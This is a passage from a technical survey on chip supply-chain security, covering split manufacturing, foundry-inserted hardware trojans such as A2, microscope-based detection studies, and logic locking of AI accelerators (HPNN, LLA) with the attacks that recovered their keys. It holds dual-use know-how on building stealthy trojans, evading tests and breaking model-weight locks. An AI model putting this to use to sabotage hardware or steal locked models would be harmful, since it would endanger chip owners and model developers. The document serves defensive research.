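The simplest way to weaken the clues is to place gates less efficiently. Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, measured how much a layout gives away with a quantity from information theory:

$$I(X;D) = H(X) - H(X|D)$$

Here $X$ records whether two gates are connected, and $D$ is the distance between them. $H(X)$ is the attacker's uncertainty about the connection before looking at the layout, and $H(X|D)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attacker knows the distance. If knowing the distance doesn't reduce the uncertainty, the difference is zero. As the researchers shuffled more of the gates in c7552, the attack's success fell roughly in line with this difference.

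Completely random placement reveals the least but can increase overheads such as wire length by up to 600 percent. The researchers therefore tried grouping gates so that connected ones fall into different groups, or so that each group contains only one type of gate. On average, these methods cut the attack's success by a factor of 5.3 with a split after the first metal layer, but only 1.7 with a split after the third. With a higher split, the visible wiring runs part of the way between connected gates, wherever they are placed.

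Wire lifting moves selected connections into the upper layers, where the untrusted foundry can't see them. One scheme that Perez and Pagliarini describe reduced the network-flow attack's success on c7552 from 98 percent to zero, but increased area by 17 percent and power by 9 percent. The designer can't lift every connection, because the upper layers have limited room.

### Laying out the wrong circuit

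Patnaik and colleagues swap connections between randomly chosen pairs of gates until the circuit gives wrong outputs for almost every input, then run the layout software on this false circuit as usual. The trusted company's wiring restores the true connections. The foundry still has its clues, but they lead it to the wrong connections. In the large circuits, the median distance between gates that are really connected rose from about 3 micrometres to between 48 and 120.

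The method reduced the network-flow attack's success from 94 percent to zero on nine small circuits. On average, it increased power by 11.5 percent and delay by 10 percent on small circuits, and by 3.5 and 2.7 percent on large ones, without needing extra area. It also allows a split after the sixth metal layer, so an older plant could add the remaining layers.

The zero applies only to the connections the researchers had swapped, and to an attack that didn't expect deception. Patnaik and colleagues accept that a foundry might know about the method and look for paths that no sensible engineer would design. They call this an open challenge. Their tests on the large circuits used an attack that only lists candidates, so they couldn't show whether anyone could rebuild the circuit.

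### A key made of upper wiring

Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues (2019), in *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing*, combine the split with logic locking. They lock the lower part with a 128-bit key, which the trusted company supplies as wiring. Each key bit is a wire from a key gate to a small cell that outputs a constant 0 or 1. The cells sit in random positions, and their wires go straight up into the hidden layers. The untrusted foundry therefore cannot use distance, direction, load or timing to work out which cell belongs to which gate.

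The network-flow attack got 51 percent of the key bits right with a split after the fourth layer and 54 percent after the sixth, about as good as random guessing. The researchers then assumed an attacker had recovered every ordinary connection and guessed the key a million times. The recovered circuits still made errors on every test.

With the lower split, the circuits took up 10 percent less area, because the locking method removes some logic, but used 20 percent more power and had 6 percent more delay. The overhead was much higher on smaller circuits. For c7552, area rose by 35 percent and power by 70 percent.

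The paper proves that an attacker can do no better than guess the key if the layout contains no clues about it. That assumption seems plausible for the placement and wiring, but the experiments didn't cover attacks such as FALL, which examine the locked logic itself. The scheme also needs trustworthy buyers, because every copy has the same key permanently wired in. If the foundry obtained one finished chip, it could find the key in the upper wiring.

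### Trojans and k-security

Most of these defences are meant to stop the foundry from learning the design. In 2013, Imeson and others instead assumed that the attacker has already stolen the complete netlist and wants to put a trojan in a particular place. To do this, the attacker has to work out which gate on the silicon corresponds to which gate in the netlist, and hidden wires can make that difficult.

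Their measure is k-security. A layout is k-secure if the foundry cannot narrow any gate down to fewer than $k$ possible gates in the netlist. Suppose a circuit has twelve NAND gates and three inverters, and the designer hides every wire. The foundry can tell an inverter from a NAND gate, but not one inverter from another, so $k$ is 3. An attacker who wants to alter one particular inverter has a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly. The attacker could instead alter all three, but that larger change would probably be easier to detect.

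This split-manufacturing defence is the most relevant to whether a foundry can alter a chip, but it adds a lot of wiring and delay. A small circuit called c432 reached a $k$ of 48 only when the designers lifted all its wires, which made the wiring 477 percent longer. Sengupta and colleagues put the method's delay overhead at about 200 percent. Later researchers added dummy gates, which help with rare gate types such as the inverters in the example. For the same circuit, a $k$ of 25 then required about 60 percent more area and about 300 percent more wiring. At that $k$, an attacker still has a 4 percent chance of success on a single attempt.

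The definition covers only targeted trojans, not random damage. Polla hoped that malicious circuits would be detectable or "simply not powered", because the trusted plant would add most of the wiring. But a trojan hidden in an altered gate would share the power supply of the gates around it.

Polla's slides also mention a more radical option in which the foreign foundry makes only a regular array of transistors and the trusted plant's wiring determines everything the chip does. The array would reveal nothing about the design, and its regularity would make additions easier to spot. According to the slides, design quality would suffer significantly. That would be hard to accept in a processor that competes on speed and power consumption.

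### Where the crosstalk wires would fall

Split manufacturing and crosstalk logic both hide information in the wiring, but a split above the lower metal lines would not hide crosstalk gates. According to Macha and colleagues, coupling is strongest in those lines, so the untrusted foundry would have both the transistors and the coupled wires, which is all it needs to identify the gates. The longer connections between gates would remain hidden, but they would be just as well hidden in an ordinary chip.

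A split below the coupled wires would hide more, because the foundry would make only the transistors. The designer would still have to remove the difference in proportions between the inverters in Macha's AND and OR gates. The trusted company would also need a plant advanced enough to make fine, closely spaced wires with accurate capacitances, and errors in those wires could cause wrong answers.

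No split in the wiring would have hidden the couplings in the Missouri group's actual chip, because those couplings were not in the wiring. The survey by Perez and Pagliarini covers 17 defences and lists no test of split manufacturing with crosstalk gates, so any estimate of how well the two would work together would be a guess. The position of the split matters in the same way for designs that store a model's weights in the upper metal layers.

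### Commercial use and the move to chiplets

In a 2020 survey, Perez and Pagliarini reported that split manufacturing was not part of the chip supply chain. A designer has to find two foundries with compatible processes that are willing to work together, but foundries compete to make the best silicon and rarely cooperate. IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries had shared a technology platform that might have helped, but it had ended by then. Few of the defences in the survey had been tried in silicon, and without mass production nobody could measure how many good chips the method would yield.

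There is little sign that this has changed. *SAFE-SiP* (2025), a proposal for authenticating chips that share a package, names the same obstacles: the shortage of trusted plants for the upper wiring, and alignment problems that may reduce yield. For an advanced AI processor, the trusted plant would have to take half-finished wafers from a foundry such as TSMC and complete them to a very high standard.

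Many large processors now consist of several smaller chips, called chiplets, mounted on an interposer, a base that contains the wires between them. Recent research splits manufacturing between the chiplets and the interposer, which is more convenient because no company has to finish another's wafer. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) proposes having untrusted foundries make the chiplets while the interposer hides the connections between them. Interposer wires are relatively coarse, and *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that trusted domestic plants can use older processes to make even active interposers, which contain transistors.

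The disadvantage is that each foundry receives the complete layout of the chiplet it makes. If one chiplet contains all the arithmetic units and their control logic, hiding its connections to memory conceals little. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) describes stacked chips in which different foundries make different layers. A designer could then divide the logic itself between foundries, but each foundry would still see everything in its own layer.

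An active interposer could protect better against tampering. All messages between chiplets would pass through its trusted circuits, which could check them and stop one chiplet from impersonating another. A chiplet with a trojan could still send wrong results in messages that correctly identify it as the sender.

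## Trojans added during manufacture and attempts to find them

Camouflage, locking and split manufacturing mainly try to keep a design secret. But a foundry may need to learn only a small part of the design to insert a hardware trojan. Researchers have built trojans into working chips to find out how small the change can be, and others have tried to detect such changes with microscopes and electrical tests.

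### Triggers and payloads

Most trojans have a payload, which does the damage, and a trigger, which activates the payload when some rare condition occurs. Some trojans have no trigger and are always active. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* that an attacker wants a trigger that is small, unlikely to go off by accident and easy to set off on purpose. These aims conflict because a trigger that responds only to a long series of unlikely events usually needs many gates, which make the trojan easier to find.

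The payload can leak data, alter the chip's behaviour or disable the chip. In an AI processor, a leaking trojan might reveal a cryptographic key through tiny variations in power use while the chip kept giving the right answers. A trojan that alters behaviour might make a permission check always succeed, or change a neural network's output for certain inputs. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes a neural-network hardware backdoor that adds at most about 0.1% to the chip's area. A disabling trojan might stop the chip at a chosen moment or make it wear out early.

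Testers who compare a chip's outputs with the correct ones could catch altered behaviour if they happened to set off the trigger, but they would miss a leak through power use because the outputs would still be correct.

A foundry can add, replace or remove circuitry, but only within limits. According to Trippel and colleagues, the customer would easily notice a larger chip, and moving existing gates to make room could disrupt the chip's timing or delay delivery, which usually takes about three months. An added trojan therefore has to fit into the gaps between existing gates.

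### Doping changes in simulated circuits

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, made trojans that needed no extra space because they added no circuitry. They changed the doping of a few existing transistors so that some gates gave a constant output whatever their inputs. The shapes of the transistors and wires stayed the same. The team first presented the idea in 2013.

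Their first target was a random number generator modelled on one in a commercial processor. Computers use such generators to make encryption keys, so the numbers have to be unpredictable. An attacker guessing a 128-bit number normally faces $2^{128}$ possibilities. The trojan fixed most of the generator's internal state at values that only the attacker would know, which left $2^n$ possibilities, with $n$ chosen by the attacker. For $n = 32$, that is about 4.3 billion, few enough for a computer to try them all.

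The numbers still looked random to anyone else because the generator scrambles its internal state with AES before producing an output. The altered generator passed its built-in self-test and, with $n = 32$, every test in NIST's standard suite for random numbers.

For their second trojan, Becker and colleagues altered part of an AES circuit designed to resist power analysis. The circuit still produced correct outputs, but its power use revealed the key to someone who knew what to look for. The common power-analysis attacks the team tried worked no better on the altered circuit than on the original.

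Both trojans existed only in simulation, so Becker and colleagues had no chip on which to test their argument that inspection with a microscope would miss them because every wiring layer looked normal. Sugawara and others later revealed such doping differences with passive voltage contrast, which is also a threat to camouflaged gates. This weakens the claim that the trojans are nearly invisible, but finding them is expensive. By one estimate, exposing the layers beneath the wiring costs 16 times as much as stopping at the wiring.

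### A2, a trojan the size of one gate

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built a trojan into a real chip. A conventional trigger counts rare events with digital logic, and the one they designed for comparison took 91 gates. A2 replaces the counter with a capacitor that gains a little charge at each event and slowly leaks it. Only a rapid series of events fills the capacitor and triggers the payload, which changes one stored bit to give an ordinary program full control of the processor. The smallest version adds a single gate to a design of about 100,000 gates.

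The researchers put A2 into a small open-source processor and had it manufactured on a 65-nanometre process. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Their paper is often cited as proof that nothing can detect such a trojan, but they tested some of the defences and only reasoned about others:

| Test or defence | What Yang and colleagues did | Outcome |
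|---|---|---|
| Running ordinary software | Ran five benchmark programs on the chip | The trojan never activated |
| Measuring power use | Measured the processor, simulated the trojan's share | The share was well below normal variation |
| Measuring signal delays | Simulated | The added delay was too small to measure in practice |
| Sensors on the chip | Argued from how the sensors work | Not tested |
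| Inspection with an electron microscope | Argued that the extra gate resembles its neighbours | Not tested |

Five programs are a small sample, and none was a security test. But the researchers designed the trigger so that ordinary software would be very unlikely to set it off, and they had to write special code to activate it.

Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, also made a 65-nanometre chip, with four encryption circuits that each contained a trojan. In every sample tested, the trojans leaked the key through the chip's power use. Inserting a trojan into the finished layout took a little over an hour. The researchers had built the chip themselves, so a foundry might need longer with an unfamiliar design, but it has about three months to do it.

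### Checking a chip without opening it

Testers look for defects using input patterns that exercise the gates in the design, but a trojan's gates are not part of that design. Becker and colleagues point out that nobody can choose patterns for gates whose location and function are unknown.

Testers can also measure power use, delays or heat, and compare them with those of a golden chip, a copy known to be free of trojans. Becker and colleagues estimate that such comparisons can detect a trojan only if it is at most 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the design. In a processor with 50 billion transistors, the smallest detectable trojan would have about 5 million. Testers could probably detect smaller trojans by measuring one region at a time, but A2 would still be far below the limit.

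A golden chip is also hard to get when the foundry is the suspect, because a trojan in the masks would be in every chip made from them. Someone would have to open a few chips to show that the rest are clean.

Yang and colleagues recommend checking the chip while it runs, using trusted circuits to monitor the untrusted ones for behaviour that the specification rules out. Runtime checks suit A2, which is hard to find until it acts. Other researchers have since made a 130-nanometre processor with an analog trojan and a monitor that raises an alarm when protected signals change abnormally. But if the same foundry makes the monitor, it could alter the monitor too. Becker and colleagues raise this objection against built-in tests in general.

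Designers can also try to leave no room for a trojan. Trippel and colleagues measured this defence on more than 60 layouts of three designs: a processor, an encryption accelerator and a signal-processing accelerator. Some published methods were ineffective. Others helped but still left tens to thousands of ways to insert a known trojan. Filling every gap with cells that would reveal tampering is impractical, because the wires also need room.

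A contest reported in 2025 had a similar result with a more modern, 7-nanometre technology. According to *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 chip designers tried to harden layouts, while three attackers tried to insert trojans. Even highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. The contest took place before manufacture, so it measured opportunities for attack, not whether a customer would have caught the finished trojan. *TroLLoc* (2024) proposes combining such hardening with logic locking.

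### Forty changes among 3.4 million gates

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether inspectors could find changes by comparing a chip with its layout. The study used four real chips from successive generations of manufacturing. A red team of researchers made ten changes per chip at random positions, and a blue team had to find them without knowing what or where they were.

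The red team could not alter finished chips, so it altered the layout files instead, according to All About Circuits. This is a reasonable substitute because the blue team still had to find where the chips differed from the layouts.

The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, which contains the gates, with a scanning electron microscope. Software lined up the images with the layout. It searched for added gates by checking for contacts where the layout showed only filler, the inactive cells that occupy unused space. It also compared each gate with a reference image of the type shown in the layout to find any that had been replaced.

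| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and other cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added gates found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added gates | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced gates found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced gates | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

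The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all replaced gates on the 28-nanometre chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. A person would have to check each alarm, which is easy enough when there are only a few hundred.

The result for added gates is encouraging and counts against Yang and colleagues' expectations of visual inspection. Even if an extra gate looks like all the others, an inspector with the layout only has to notice that it shouldn't be there. However, nobody has run this test on A2.

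The 28-nanometre images covered about 0.96 square millimetres. At the same rates, inspecting an 800-square-millimetre AI processor would take more than three years on one microscope and produce about 300,000 false alarms. Using several microscopes would reduce the time, and inspectors could concentrate on the control logic. But the most advanced chips also have smaller features than any chip in the study.

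The study could not test changes to the doping, because the images don't show it, or changes to the wiring above the gates or the manufacturing process. If a crosstalk chip had its couplings in the wires, as its inventors eventually intended, the study's method would therefore miss alterations to them. Inspectors would see the right transistors in the right places even if a gate's function had changed.

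### Gates with opposite functions and the same appearance

The red team also chose its changes at random, while a real attacker would choose carefully. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues re-examined the same images to find out whether the three misses came from poor pictures or from the gates themselves. They averaged pictures of up to 50 copies of each gate type to remove noise, and then scored how closely two types resembled each other:

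$$s = \frac{\text{contacts in matching positions}}{\text{all contacts in both gates}}$$

Two gates with 16 contacts in total, 12 of which match, score 0.75. A score of 1 means that the gates are indistinguishable by their contacts alone. Pairs of gates with different functions scored an average of 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28-nanometre one. Of these pairs, five scored 1 on the 28-nanometre chip, one each on the 90- and 40-nanometre chips, and none on the 65-nanometre chip.

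Most of the look-alikes were pairs of a gate and its inverse, such as XOR and XNOR. This is about the worst confusion for security, because swapping the two reverses a decision.

The new method found every change that the red team had made, including the three that the original study missed. Ordinary statistics were enough to catch those three, though Steffen Becker, one of the original researchers, had suggested in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning might do so. The new method raised fewer false alarms on three chips but many more on the 65-nanometre chip, where bright spots in the images resembled contacts. When Dorschel and colleagues tested swaps between the look-alike gates, their method usually failed too.

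They then designed a trojan for a small open-source processor that makes its permission check always succeed. This required swapping three gates in a 65-nanometre layout and two in a 28-nanometre one. They didn't manufacture either version, but they could tell that the inspection would have missed the swaps because the published images include the same kinds of gate. The trojan has no trigger, so a tester who tried a forbidden operation would notice it.

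To remedy this, the researchers laid out the 28-nanometre processor again without the nine gate types that form the look-alike pairs, which increased its area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by only 0.022 percent. A foundry could still insert one of those gates, but it would no longer resemble the gate it replaced. More sensitive imaging might also distinguish some look-alikes by their doping, at much greater cost. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse on more advanced processes, though they base this on only one 28-nanometre gate library.

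### Other detection research in 2026

Much of the other recent work uses machine learning. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (2026) and *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) treat a circuit as a graph, a network of connected points, and look for suspicious parts. Such methods usually start from a netlist or design code, so they suit trojans hidden in a block bought from an outside vendor. A foundry's change never appears in the designer's netlist. To use these methods on it, someone would first have to photograph the chip and reconstruct a netlist from the images, and comparing the images directly with the layout may be simpler.

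Testers can look for trojans in a finished chip by measuring its power use. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) applies machine learning to these measurements, and an article by Baltagi, Nasser and Baghdadi (2026) does so for AI accelerators. Testers might depend less on a golden chip when checking an accelerator, because they could compare its many identical arithmetic units with each other. That would not work for the control logic, which has fewer duplicates.

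In May 2026, North Dakota State University announced research on trojans that show up only under abnormal conditions that an attacker can cause (NDSU, 2026). Ponugoti, one of the researchers, said that they look "completely innocent under every existing security test" but that tools to find them now exist. "Every" is a strong claim, but it fits the pattern of the field, in which a new trojan defeats the known tests and a new test then finds it.

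### What a foundry has to understand

The published trojans differ a good deal in how much of a chip the attacker has to understand:

| Change | What the attacker has to find | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making the whole chip wear out early | Nothing | Proposed, not built |
| Leaking a key through power use | The encryption circuit | Manufactured by Perez and Pagliarini |
| Making random numbers predictable | Where the generator stores its state | Simulated by Becker and colleagues |
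| Making a permission check always succeed | The few gates that decide | Laid out by Dorschel and colleagues |
| Letting a program take control | The bit that grants control and a signal for the trigger | Manufactured by Yang and colleagues |

Shiyanovskii and others proposed in 2010 that a foundry could sabotage chips by adjusting its process so that transistors age faster. The adjustment affects every transistor, so the foundry would not need to know what any of them does. It is hard to detect because the customer would have to take apart and measure many chips. But it gives the attacker little control. Becker and colleagues note that nobody could predict exactly when the chips would fail, and the attack can't leak information.

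Obscurity can't hinder sabotage of this kind. It could hinder the other four changes in the table, because each requires the attacker to find a particular circuit, but the evidence suggests it might not delay the attacker for long. Yang and colleagues had laid out their processor, so they knew the names of its signals. They report that they could also find the bit they wanted in a netlist without meaningful names, by simulating test programs and watching what changed. A published specification, which most processors have, makes this easier. Becker and colleagues needed no detailed knowledge of the target circuit for their key-leaking trojan, because they used simulation to find where a change would work.

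These methods require simulating the chip. A foundry can simulate a crosstalk chip after parasitic extraction. A locked chip, or one whose gates receive their functions later, is a better obstacle because the foundry can't simulate it correctly without the key.

Split manufacturing can leave a foundry unsure which of several identical gates is its target, and k-security measures that uncertainty. Yang and colleagues doubt that the usual split would stop the A2 trojan, because the untrusted foundry makes the part containing the bit that A2 changes and might infer enough of the missing wiring. They think a split at the lowest metal layer could work if it were possible to manufacture.

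### Inspecting a design that is meant to be hard to read

Hiding a chip's function could also backfire by making the chip harder for its owner to inspect. None of these studies tested this on camouflaged or crosstalk chips, but two of them provide indirect support.

Becker and colleagues point out that their doping changes closely resemble a commercial camouflage technique. They argue that the trojan is practical partly because manufacturers already make such gates. The resemblance also means that whatever stops a reverse engineer from reading a gate could stop the owner from noticing that someone has changed it.

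Dorschel and colleagues found that inspection fails when gates with different functions look the same, and they recommend gate libraries in which every type is visibly different. Camouflage, however, requires different gates to look alike. If a NAND, a NOR and an XOR share one appearance, a foundry could swap any of them for another and the pictures would still match the layout.

An owner who has the original design can in principle check hidden logic made of crosstalk gates without working out what each gate does, because the gates' functions depend on dimensions that an inspector can measure. But the inspector would have to measure the length and spacing of wires in three dimensions, and perhaps identify the insulator between them, instead of counting contacts. A small change in spacing is also harder to distinguish from ordinary manufacturing variation than a missing gate is, though a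 change large enough to turn an AND into an OR should be noticeable.

The argument applies only weakly to designs that receive their functions after manufacture. If every gate should have identical transistors, as in the scheme of Kim and colleagues, an inspector can look for any gate that differs from the rest. Such a design could hide its function from the foundry and still be easy to check. The owner would also have to check that the circuits that store and deliver the codes are intact.

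### Allegations and confirmed cases

Public concern about foundries goes back at least to 2005, when the Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the US Department of Defense, warned about military reliance on chips made abroad. Researchers have since demonstrated trojans in chips they made for the purpose. As of January 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a real product, and no case involving a foundry appears to have become public since.

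*Malicious Hardware*, a web page by the university research group Rice SIMS, states that researchers at Cambridge reported trojans in commercial chips. It doesn't attribute them to a foundry, and a designer could equally have added a hidden function. The semiconductor industry association SEMI calls hardware trojans a "tangible, not theoretical" threat. That is true in the sense that trojans can be built, but it is a judgement about risk and doesn't identify a foundry that has inserted one.

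In 2010 the US authorities charged the chip broker VisionTech with selling counterfeit chips, many of them destined for uses such as train brakes, fighter-jet radar and missile control. Becker and colleagues cite the case because it makes a malicious chip in the supply chain easier to imagine. But VisionTech was a reseller, and it was accused of selling fakes, not of altering a customer's design during manufacture.

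Foundry trojans may have gone undetected or undisclosed, but attackers may also have easier options. Hicks, one of the A2 researchers, told Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that inserting a trojan is much easier at the design stage, in a purchased block or in the design code, and that he expected attacks there before any at foundries. Hidden wiring would not help against a trojan in a purchased block, because the designer would hide the trojan along with the rest of the chip.

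## Locked AI accelerators: keys that a model needs to work

The locks described so far hide a circuit. On most AI accelerators, the model is worth more than the circuit, and the foundry never receives the model's weights. The weights are more likely to leak later, from a cloud provider or a customer who runs the model on its own machines. Researchers have therefore adapted logic locking to protect models. The owner alters the weights so that even a leaked copy works properly only on chips that hold a secret key.

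Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights only until the chip decrypts them for use. A locked model's weights stay altered even in the chip's memory, and the chip compensates for the alteration during the calculation. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) calls this hard locking. Soft locking lets a model run on other chips but degrades its performance there.

### HPNN and flipped neurons

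A neuron in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It then applies an activation function. A common one, ReLU, passes positive sums on unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) proposed the hardware-protected neural network, or HPNN, in which selected neurons also depend on a key bit $k$:

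$$y = \text{ReLU}\left((-1)^k (w \cdot x + b)\right)$$

The chip flips the sign of the sum $w \cdot x + b$ if $k$ is 1 and leaves it unchanged if $k$ is 0. If the sum is 3, the neuron outputs 3 when $k$ is 0, but 0 when $k$ is 1. A wrong key bit therefore silences a neuron that should be active or activates one that should be silent.

The owner trains the network with the key in place, so the weights adapt to the flips, and then publishes the weights. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that using the weights without the key reduced accuracy by 73.22 to 80.17 percent. They also found that the scheme withstood attempts to repair the model with further training.

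In 2024 Li, Zhao and colleagues at Northwestern University broke it in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*. They assumed that the attacker has the published weights and can query a licensed chip but can't open it. The SAT attack is impractical on large neural networks, so they devised another method, which recovered every key bit in all 12 of their tests. The table gives the results for the longest key they tried on each network.

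| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, right key | Average accuracy, random wrong keys | Time to recover key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with two hidden layers | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | Under 1 second |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 10 seconds |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 112 minutes |

The fourth column shows that a wrong key barely affected the two larger networks, so a thief wouldn't need the right one. This is almost as bad for HPNN as the results in the fifth column. The losses reported in 2020 were much larger, probably because the later tests locked at most 196 neurons, a small share of a large network.

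The Northwestern group concluded that HPNN-style locks, and every variant they could foresee, were insecure, and a year later they published their own lock.

### Why LLA looks for outliers

In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set out to lock large generative models, including the language models behind chatbots. These models tolerate so much damage that a lock that disturbs a few hundred random neurons is likely to have no effect. The paper cites one study in which removing a quarter of the layers of Llama2-13B reduced its performance only slightly, and another in which more than 95 percent of the neurons in certain layers of OPT-175B were inactive during use.

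Large language models contain outliers, abnormally large values that tend to appear in the same positions from one layer to the next. In a study of Llama-7B, suppressing six of the top outliers harmed the model more than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. LLA therefore locks the neurons that produce outliers.

A language model of this kind is a stack of blocks. Each block contains a feed-forward network, which expands the list of numbers representing a word or part of a word, applies an activation function and compresses the list again. In one model in the study, the list grows from 3,072 numbers to 9,216 and then shrinks back. The neurons that LLA can lock are those that produce the 9,216 numbers.

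To choose among them, the owner runs random inputs through the model and notes which of the block's outputs are, on average, more than five times as large as the mean. These are the outliers. Each neuron $j$ then gets a score:

$$s_j = \bar{u}_j \sum_{i \in O} |W_{j,i}|$$

Here $\bar{u}_j$ is the average size of the neuron's value, $O$ is the set of outlier outputs, and $W_{j,i}$ is the weight that connects the neuron to output $i$. If $\bar{u}_j$ is 2 and the neuron has weights of 3 and −4 to two outliers, it scores 14. With weights of 0.1 to each, it would score 0.4. The owner locks the neurons with the highest scores.

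All of them are in the first block where outliers appear. Outliers keep their positions in later blocks, so if the owner locked a later block instead, an attacker could learn from the earlier ones where to look.

### Shuffling the values and spreading them out

LLA shuffles values instead of flipping their signs. It divides the locked neurons into groups, usually of 16, and the key determines how the chip reorders the values in each group. The owner has rearranged the next layer's weights to match the order that the right key produces, so a wrong key sends values to the wrong weights.

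If only a few of the locked neurons are critical, shuffling alone would let an attacker concentrate on those and ignore the others. LLA therefore first applies a rotation, a calculation that spreads the large values evenly over all the locked positions. For example, one such rotation turns the values 2, 8, 0 and 0 into 5, −3, 5 and −3. No single value dominates any more, so an attacker has to get most of the order right to benefit.

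The rotation and the shuffle don't change what the model computes, because each can be undone exactly. Apart from a preliminary step that moves the chosen neurons to the front of the list, the locked block computes

$$Y = \sigma(XW_{\text{up}})\,R\,K\,(K^{\top}R^{\top}W_{\text{down}})$$

where $X$ is the input, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ are the weights that expand and compress the list. $R$ is the rotation and $K$ is the shuffle, while $K^{\top}$ and $R^{\top}$ undo them. The owner multiplies out the bracket in advance and publishes only the result. The chip supplies $K$ from its key. If the key is right, everything cancels and the model works as before. If it is wrong, the shuffle and its inverse don't match.

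Unlike HPNN, this doesn't require any training, so an owner can lock a model that already exists.

### What the accelerator needs

Many AI accelerators do most of their computation in a systolic array, a grid of small units that multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours. LLA adds a locking module at the array's output. The module consists of switches with two inputs and two outputs. Each switch passes its signals straight through or swaps them, depending on one key bit. Delay circuits make the signals arrive together. Trigger logic applies the key only when the array reaches the locked step. At all other times the signals keep their original order, so the chip can also run ordinary models.

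A group of 16 values needs 56 switches, or 3.5 key bits per neuron. The 7,168 key bits in the paper's headline result therefore lock 2,048 neurons, in 128 groups. As with crosstalk gates, the number of settings overstates the uncertainty, because 56 bits have about 3,400 times as many settings as there are ways to order 16 values. Even so, 128 groups have far too many distinct orders to try them all.

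Li and colleagues report an overhead of less than 0.1 percent for this key, in arithmetic rather than chip area or power. This is plausible, because rotating 2,048 values takes about 4 million multiplications, while a model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion for each word or part of a word. The group ran its experiments on a workstation with one graphics card and didn't manufacture a chip, so the area and power needed for the extra circuits are less certain.

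### Wrong keys and attempts to find the right one

The researchers locked four language models from the Minitron family, two with about 4 billion weights and two with about 8 billion. With the right key, the models answered between 55 and 65 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers also tried ten random wrong keys for each configuration. With HPNN, the wrong keys lowered scores only slightly in most cases, whereas with LLA they made the models "unusable in all configurations". The researchers plotted the scores but did not list them.

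They also removed or replaced parts of the scheme to see which ones mattered. When they chose the block or the neurons without regard to outliers, wrong keys did little damage. Without the rotation, some wrong keys still gave fairly good results because they happened to leave most of the critical neurons in place. When the researchers replaced only the shuffling with sign flips, an attack recovered one model's entire key.

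The researchers tested two kinds of attack for finding the right order, each with and without access to a working model. One evolved candidate keys by selection and mutation, and the other adjusted an approximate key step by step, much as training adjusts weights. The step-by-step attack with a working model did best. It restored at most 86 percent of the locked neurons to their original positions when there were 256 of them, and at most 38 percent when there were 8,192.

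The second result is good, but it comes from a different configuration than the headline overhead. Locking 8,192 neurons takes 28,672 key bits and about 16 times as much arithmetic for the rotation, which is still small at nearly 1 percent of the model's total by the same rough estimate. The time limit is a bigger concern. Each attack ran for at most two hours on one graphics card, while a cloud provider that wanted a valuable model could use thousands of cards for weeks.

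Li and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement for the whole locked block. This is a serious limitation, because the published file contains the rest of the model in working order. LLA is also less effective on very small models, which lack prominent outliers.

Independent tests of LLA would be useful, since HPNN also looked strong until other researchers attacked it. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found a weakness shared by several related schemes that hide weights behind secret permutations, scaling and masks. However, those schemes protect modified versions of public models and use a different hardware design.

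### If the foundry is the attacker

LLA's threat model covers dishonest users, cloud providers and network providers, who may work together. They have the published weights and some of the training data, and they can query a working model. But they can't read the key from the chip or run an unauthorised model on it.

The list doesn't include the foundry, although the paper describes LLA as a defence against "various supply chain threats". Any claim about what a foundry could do is therefore an inference from the design and from research on ordinary logic locking.

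A foundry with only the layout file would probably learn little about the key. It would see the switches and where the key enters, but LLA follows Kerckhoffs's principle, so its security doesn't depend on hiding them. If the owner loads the key after manufacture and keeps the foundry away from working chips, neither the layout nor the published weights contain the key in readable form.

Whether the foundry can learn the key depends largely on where the chip keeps it. Li and colleagues list several options, including tamper-proof memory and a camouflaged circuit layout. The foundry would learn the key from a camouflaged layout because it has to build the camouflage. Another option is a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a number from tiny random differences between chips. That number doesn't exist until the foundry makes the chip, so it can't be in the layout, but whoever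 tests the chip first might be able to record it.

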